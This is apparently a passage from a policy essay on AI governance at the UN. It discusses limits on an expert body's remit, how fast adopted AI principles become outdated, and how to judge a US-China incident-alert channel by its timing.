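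Such a body would also need a firm limit on what it may decide. China's 2024 standard for chatbots shows how a technical document can determine which political answers a model may give. Experts can reasonably decide how to measure whether a model obeys a shutdown order, but decisions about what a model owes a petitioner should go back to whoever has authority over the principles, even if that takes another year.

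### Timing the next alert

To check how quickly principles become outdated, researchers could ask specialists which provisions in the AI texts that governments had adopted by September 2024 had become useless by the time of the Geneva meeting. If nearly all of these provisions were thresholds, definitions and test methods, the UN could negotiate values slowly as long as it delegated the rest. If the specialists also found that the principles no longer covered what AI agents do, delegation would not be enough, and the negotiations would have to speed up.

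The next serious incident will test the US-China channel. Even a year later, the two governments could publish the times at which the developer discovered the problem and at which the other government and any affected third country learned of it. An alert that arrived within a day would show that a five-day deal can work without the machinery that Asia Society thought necessary. If the third country learned of the incident from the news, it would have good reason to ask in New York for the same warning.
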